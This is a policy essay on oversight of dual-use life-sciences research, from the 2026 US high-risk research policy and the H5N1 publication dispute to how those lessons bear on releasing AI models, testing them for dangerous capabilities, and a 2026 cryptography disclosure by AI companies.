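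Oversight of private research is another gap that has narrowed but not closed. Institutions that take federal life-science money must now check all their work in the field and report any privately funded projects of concern each year. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, though refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal funds. According to a footnote, stopping such research nationwide would require legislation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety and security, and the main exception covers only the possession, use and transfer of certain agents and toxins. A Senate bill, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board.

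### Clear standard or vague one?

Officials and some scientists disagree about whether the new definition is clear. ASPR, the federal preparedness office, presents the policy as "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective ones. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear its vague wording will complicate the rules.

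Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Both had reviewed the National Academies report in draft. Their comments appear in a Chinese-language article on Huxiu (2026), which also reports that about half of the 40 projects on hold since 2025 concern tuberculosis. That share is surprising for a list of experiments that might start a pandemic, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Other specialists, in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), worry that the restrictions will leave the country less ready for outbreaks.

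Some of this vagueness comes with giving up a list. The 2012 rules were predictable because anyone could check whether a project involved one of 15 agents, but they missed risks outside that list. The new rules could catch a danger that nobody had listed, but much depends on how reviewers interpret phrases such as "substantial risk". The policy defines "potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider more than trivial, which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. Published decisions would clarify the rules more than further definitions would. The review body has to report on its recommendations every year.

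In late 2026 there was little evidence of how the policy worked in practice. It set deadlines of 18 October for the review body and 17 November for the agencies' guidance, although another passage allows 180 days for the guidance, which would run to January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept the suspended projects on hold until the agency set its own requirements. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a running list for researchers, still listed that guidance as pending.

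### Research without a laboratory

The 2026 policy covers computational work when a proposal includes plans to make or modify an organism designed on a computer. It does not ban purely computational research, including software for designing new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign "entity of concern". Wein and Liu could therefore build their milk model today without triggering the ban, so on this point the policy explicitly chooses to leave the gap in finding 7 open. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

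One defence of that choice is that a design on a computer can't infect anyone, and the government can step in when somebody tries to make it. Makers usually need to order synthetic DNA. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that technology executives and scientists called in June for a law requiring sellers to screen such orders and keep records. Under guidance that NIH issued on 13 November, by July 2027 the researchers it funds must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Screening could stop someone from ordering the genes of a dangerous virus, but it wouldn't address a paper like the milk study, where the concern is information about a food system's vulnerabilities.

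The National Academies took up computational biology twice in 2025, once in a workshop on the benefits and risks of sharing such research. The workshop's proceedings, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, record the opinions of individual speakers, which the Academies do not endorse. A speaker's proposal to restrict a model or dataset is therefore not an Academies finding.

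The other was a consensus report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, published in March 2025, and unlike the 2017 report it made recommendations. Its committee judged that AI tools trained on biological data could help design fairly simple things, such as toxins, but could not design a new virus, largely because suitable training data did not exist. Part of that judgment was out of date by September 2025, when a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford reported working viruses with AI-designed genomes, although these viruses infect only bacteria.

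The consensus committee wanted the government to monitor datasets as well as models, using what it called an "if-then" strategy. If someone assembles data that could support a dangerous capability, agencies should start looking for models that have it. If such a model appears, they should look for what people are making with it. The committee also wanted public investment in biological data for AI developers, because useful tools depend on the same supply of data. The if-then strategy moves early review another step back, from the experiment to the data that someone might use to design it. It also requires agencies to predict which data will matter, which may be as hard as predicting an experiment's result from a grant proposal.

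## How is the report used in debates about AI, and does the comparison hold?

People who write about AI seem to argue from the H5N1 affair, DURC policy or other National Academies studies, and seldom from the 2017 report itself. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), on whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more, cites neither the report nor DURC policy. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) also cites neither, and its source on biology is a World Health Organization manual on laboratory safety. A companion paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019), relies on a 2006 article about dual use. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) cites National Academies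 reports from 2004, 2006 and 2018, but not the one from 2017.

Readers can still check what these writers say about biology against the report, because it covers the same events and policies. The report supports some of their claims much better than others.

### What writers on AI take from biology

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) presents the H5N1 dispute and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as evidence that scientists may restrict dissemination when the danger to public health is severe. Neither is a good example, because both H5N1 papers appeared in full and Asilomar was about which experiments to run and how to run them safely. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020), on language technology research, similarly counts Ron Fouchier's H5N1 work among "censored" science, though it notes that the Dutch government granted the export licence.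 The restriction on the botulinum toxin sequence would be a better precedent, though it lasted only about 14 months.

Whittlestone and Ovadya claimed instead that biotechnology and computer security have "established procedures and institutions" for deciding when to restrict release. Their example from biology was the sorting of microorganisms into risk levels. The Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder organisation that ran a project on publication norms, also suggested that AI researchers might adopt such levels, with a different publication strategy for each. But in biology the levels are used for biosafety, to decide what clothing and airlocks a laboratory needs to prevent an accident, rather than whether a journal should publish a paper. On publication, the National Academies committee found that journals had no shared policy and no systematic source of government advice. Ovadya and Whittlestone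 warned that a field may have norms on paper without using them widely or benefiting from them, and biology is a good example.

The Partnership on AI was closer to the committee's view elsewhere. It cited the H5N1 and horsepox papers to show that biologists had not resolved how to publish responsibly. Its white paper made six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It also raised the idea of a pool of experts, bound by non-disclosure agreements, who could advise on difficult publication decisions. Such a pool would fill a gap similar to the one the committee found in biology.

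*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that restricting publications might do little harm to AI research if the number restricted stayed very small, "as in biotechnology". The journals' own counts support the claim about biology, but they don't show that restricting so few papers was enough, since nobody knows how many dangerous papers reviewers missed. There is also no particular reason to expect the same proportion in AI.

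The report better supports Pannu and colleagues, who want developers and governments to test biological AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a pathogen more transmissible, rather than for knowledge of particular pathogens. The committee likewise found that a fixed list was both too narrow and too broad. The US policy of July 2026 also dropped the list, and scientists then complained that the policy's wording was vague. Pannu and colleagues' proposal would partly address that complaint by using standard tests and setting in advance the score that triggers a response.

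Some ethicists would go further and treat research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as DURC. They have adapted the NSABB's seven kinds of experiment to generative AI, and they hope the label would draw political attention and help divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. But on their reading the whole field qualifies, so the label can't be used to choose which projects to examine. The NSABB replaced "dual use" with DURC because the older term had the same defect.

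### Who pays for the research

The DURC policies worked mainly through federal grants, and the 2026 policy also works through federal support, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes. Private companies develop the most capable AI models and don't depend on research grants. The largest gap in DURC policy is privately funded work, so if Congress copied the policy for AI, it would leave out most of the work that people worry about.

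Congress can still regulate companies directly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

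Power to block a release would go well beyond what the government could do about the H5N1 papers, where the NSABB could only advise and officials could only make requests. Supporters of these bills can cite the 2017 report as evidence that rules tied to funding leave gaps, but not as support for mandatory approval. Opponents can point to its finding that the First Amendment strongly limits control over research the government did not fund. A court might see a rule about selling access to a model as ordinary product regulation. A rule against posting open weights looks more like a restriction on publishing, and the litigation over 3-D printed guns ended without settling how far the government can go in restricting that kind of publication.

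Companies can also review their own work, as journals review submissions. But their incentives differ from those of a university scientist, who usually needs to publish. A company may gain from secrecy, and the Partnership on AI warned that a company could describe its policy as responsible publication when its real aim was to protect intellectual property. It also noted pressures to release, such as the advantage of having others build on a company's software. An outside reviewer of a company's decisions would therefore need to look for needless secrecy as well as careless release.

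### Access without the weights

Redaction with controlled access failed for the H5N1 papers partly because nobody had a system for getting the details to the right people and keeping them secret afterwards. AI developers can control access more easily, by letting customers use a model over the internet while keeping the weights on their own computers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* called this "central access licensing" and asked whether it could allow wide use with less misuse.

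Hosting a model on the developer's servers resolves several of the questions that Philip Campbell of *Nature* put to the committee. The developer holds the sensitive material, decides who qualifies for access, and never has to send the weights to a university that might leak them. It can also end a user's access by closing the account, whereas nobody can withdraw the details of a mutation from a virologist who has already read them.

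Hosted models still have drawbacks. Outside scientists can use them but can't fully examine them, which is close to Campbell's complaint that nobody can check a result when the key data are missing. Restricting access also concentrates power in whoever controls it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* acknowledges this but still favours a range of access levels, arguing that openness may help attackers more than defenders for some risks, including biological ones. A hosted model can also still reveal dangerous information, such as how to make a toxin, and closing the user's account afterwards doesn't take that information back.

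Releasing a model's weights raises the same problem as publishing research, because people generally can't undo wider access to a technology. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this an "access ratchet". It matters particularly for biological models because, as Pannu and colleagues found, academic norms and incentives push scientists to release both code and weights.

AI developers who tried a middle course, giving weights only to approved researchers, ran into the difficulties that biologists had predicted. In 2019 the makers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news so that others could study and detect it, gave the larger versions to researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone several months later. Ovadya and Whittlestone described the vetting of such requests as often "error-prone ad-hoc Googling". They wanted a proper vetting system, much as the NSABB had asked the government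 to build one for biology in 2012.

Secrecy may also fail because someone else repeats the work. When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 language model that year, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that holding it back was futile. The World Health Organization's experts had objected to redacting the H5N1 papers on similar grounds. This objection weakens as models become more expensive to train. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that published weights are most useful to people who couldn't afford to train the model themselves.

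### When is early?

The committee preferred to act before an experiment began, and several writers on AI want the same for their field. Brenneis (2025) argues in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* for measures early in the research process because AI is hard to govern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls for assessment of AI-enabled biology before and during the research.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also liked the idea but thought it would be hard to apply, because much AI research produces general capabilities that people can use for many purposes. A reviewer can see the danger in a plan to make H5N1 spread between ferrets more easily than in a plan to train a larger language model, when even the developers may not know what the model will be able to do. In this respect, training a general model is more like the mousepox experiment, where the worrying result was a surprise,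 than like the H5N1 work.

"Early" could therefore mean before training, before a company's own staff start using the model, or before release. Pannu and colleagues want models tested before deployment, though they also want developers to disclose before training what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. By the committee's standard, a test before deployment is late, because a dangerous model would already exist.

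But one of the committee's main objections to late review, that the results may already be out, is weaker for AI models. Fouchier had described the H5N1 results at a conference by the time the NSABB saw them, whereas a company can finish training a model and keep the weights to itself, so a decision not to release it can still work. The committee's point about wasted effort does apply to AI, since a company that has paid for a large training run has a strong reason to release the model.

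Review before release also does not address harm from internal use. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators inside companies could help with this.

Another way to avoid choosing between early and late review is to review a project several times. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a process for biosecurity research at RAND, a policy research organisation, including its work on AI in biology. Researchers assess a project before approval, again within eight weeks of the start (and no later than the midpoint), and again at the end. They score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. Depending on the assessment, the research may be published as normal, published without the hazardous details, shared only with selected readers, or not done at all.

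An AI company could copy the timing by holding checks before training, during it, before internal use and before release. It would also need to make one person or group responsible throughout. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that moves from research to operational use, where oversight is fragmented and can leave no one responsible.

### Testing a model and judging a paper

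The NSABB split over Fouchier's revised paper largely because its members disagreed about how much the data would help an attacker, and they had no way to test this.

Testers can measure whether an AI model helps people do harm. Pannu and colleagues describe three common methods. Testers can ask the model a fixed set of questions, try to get dangerous help from it, or compare how well people do a task with and without it. Finding that a model is harmless is useful too, since it would show that the model needs no restrictions. The ability to run these tests is probably the strongest reason to think that pre-release review of AI can work better than publication review did in biology. The committee complained that experts had no agreed framework for assessing risk and benefit, and test results would at least give them the same evidence to argue about.

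Tests don't settle everything that divided the NSABB, though. They can show that a model helps a novice, but not how many novices want to hurt anyone or what else would stop them. Some tests are also dangerous, because someone has to make a virus designed by a model to find out whether it works. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure a similar skill on something harmless. A good score on the proxy doesn't necessarily mean that the model could do the dangerous task.

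A test also covers only the model and tools that the testers had. Ovadya and Whittlestone described a "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that look harmless on their own become dangerous when combined. In 2025 Pannu and colleagues found no study of how the risks change when someone connects a language model to a biological model and a robotic laboratory. When such tools appear, a developer that hosts its model can test it again and add restrictions. If the developer has already released the weights, it can still repeat the test but can't do much about a bad result.

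### Do defenders gain as much from publication?

Scientists who opposed redaction in biology often argued that vaccine developers and health officials needed the data. In 2019, critics of OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 made a similar argument, that defenders needed the model to prepare. They took it from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the vendor time to fix it. OpenAI borrowed from the same field when it called the gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had borrowed too readily from a field where publication is unusually good for defence.

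They proposed weighing what attackers gain from a paper against what defenders gain. Attackers gain little if they would have found the result anyway or can't use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the paper, if more people then work on a solution, if a solution exists, and if it is easy to spread.

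Software flaws do well on this test because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and deliver it through automatic updates. Some pathogens do badly because scientists may have no vaccine even when they understand the virus, as with HIV. Nuclear engineering does even worse, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI is less like software than most people in the debate had assumed, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. No patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. The Partnership on AI noted that, with realistic fake video, it may not even be clear whom to warn. Detection tools help, but attackers can adapt to them. When Grover's makers filtered its articles through their detector, the ones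 that got through were harder to detect unless the makers retrained the detector on many of the new examples.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance "in a significant fraction of cases". That fraction may be less than half, and they left out the wider benefits of open science, so their conclusion is not an argument for secrecy in general. They were writing when fake text and speech were the main worries. The balance may be different for AI that finds software flaws, because fixes for those flaws are easy to spread.

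The framework is useful for biology as well. The NSABB's dispute over whether the H5N1 data would improve surveillance was, in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, about whether defenders could use what they learned. A similar question is whether attackers can use what they learn. Atanda and colleagues report that al-Qaeda began an anthrax programme in 2001 after its deputy leader had studied Western biomedical publications, and that it used journal articles to help set up a rudimentary laboratory. The group never managed an anthrax attack, so reading the literature was not enough in this case.

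Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Reviewers in biology could use that rule too.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 two AI companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

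There is a good case for delay under Shevlane and Dafoe's test. A solution exists, but organisations need time to adopt it, and publishing the methods now would help attackers before most defenders had finished. Defenders can move to the newer standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones, although knowing which algorithms were weak would help them decide which systems to change first.

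The delay may be short. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could too, although few others have models as capable as the unreleased ones these companies were testing.

As with the botulinum toxin, the discoverers decided who would learn the details. But the California laboratory reportedly refused to share its strain and sequence with key government agencies, whereas the AI companies told the government before they told the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by the US, then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). That is a better outside check than the toxin had in its first year, but it still depended on whom the companies chose to tell, and other cryptographers have to trust the agencies.

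The case also raises a problem that the H5N1 reviewers never faced. Withholding a paper on bird flu kept the method from anyone who couldn't work it out themselves. Here AI models helped find the weaknesses, so a company that later releases one of those models might enable its customers to find them again. Keeping the methods secret would then achieve little unless the company also tested whether the model would repeat the discovery for a customer, and blocked it from doing so until enough of the internet had switched.
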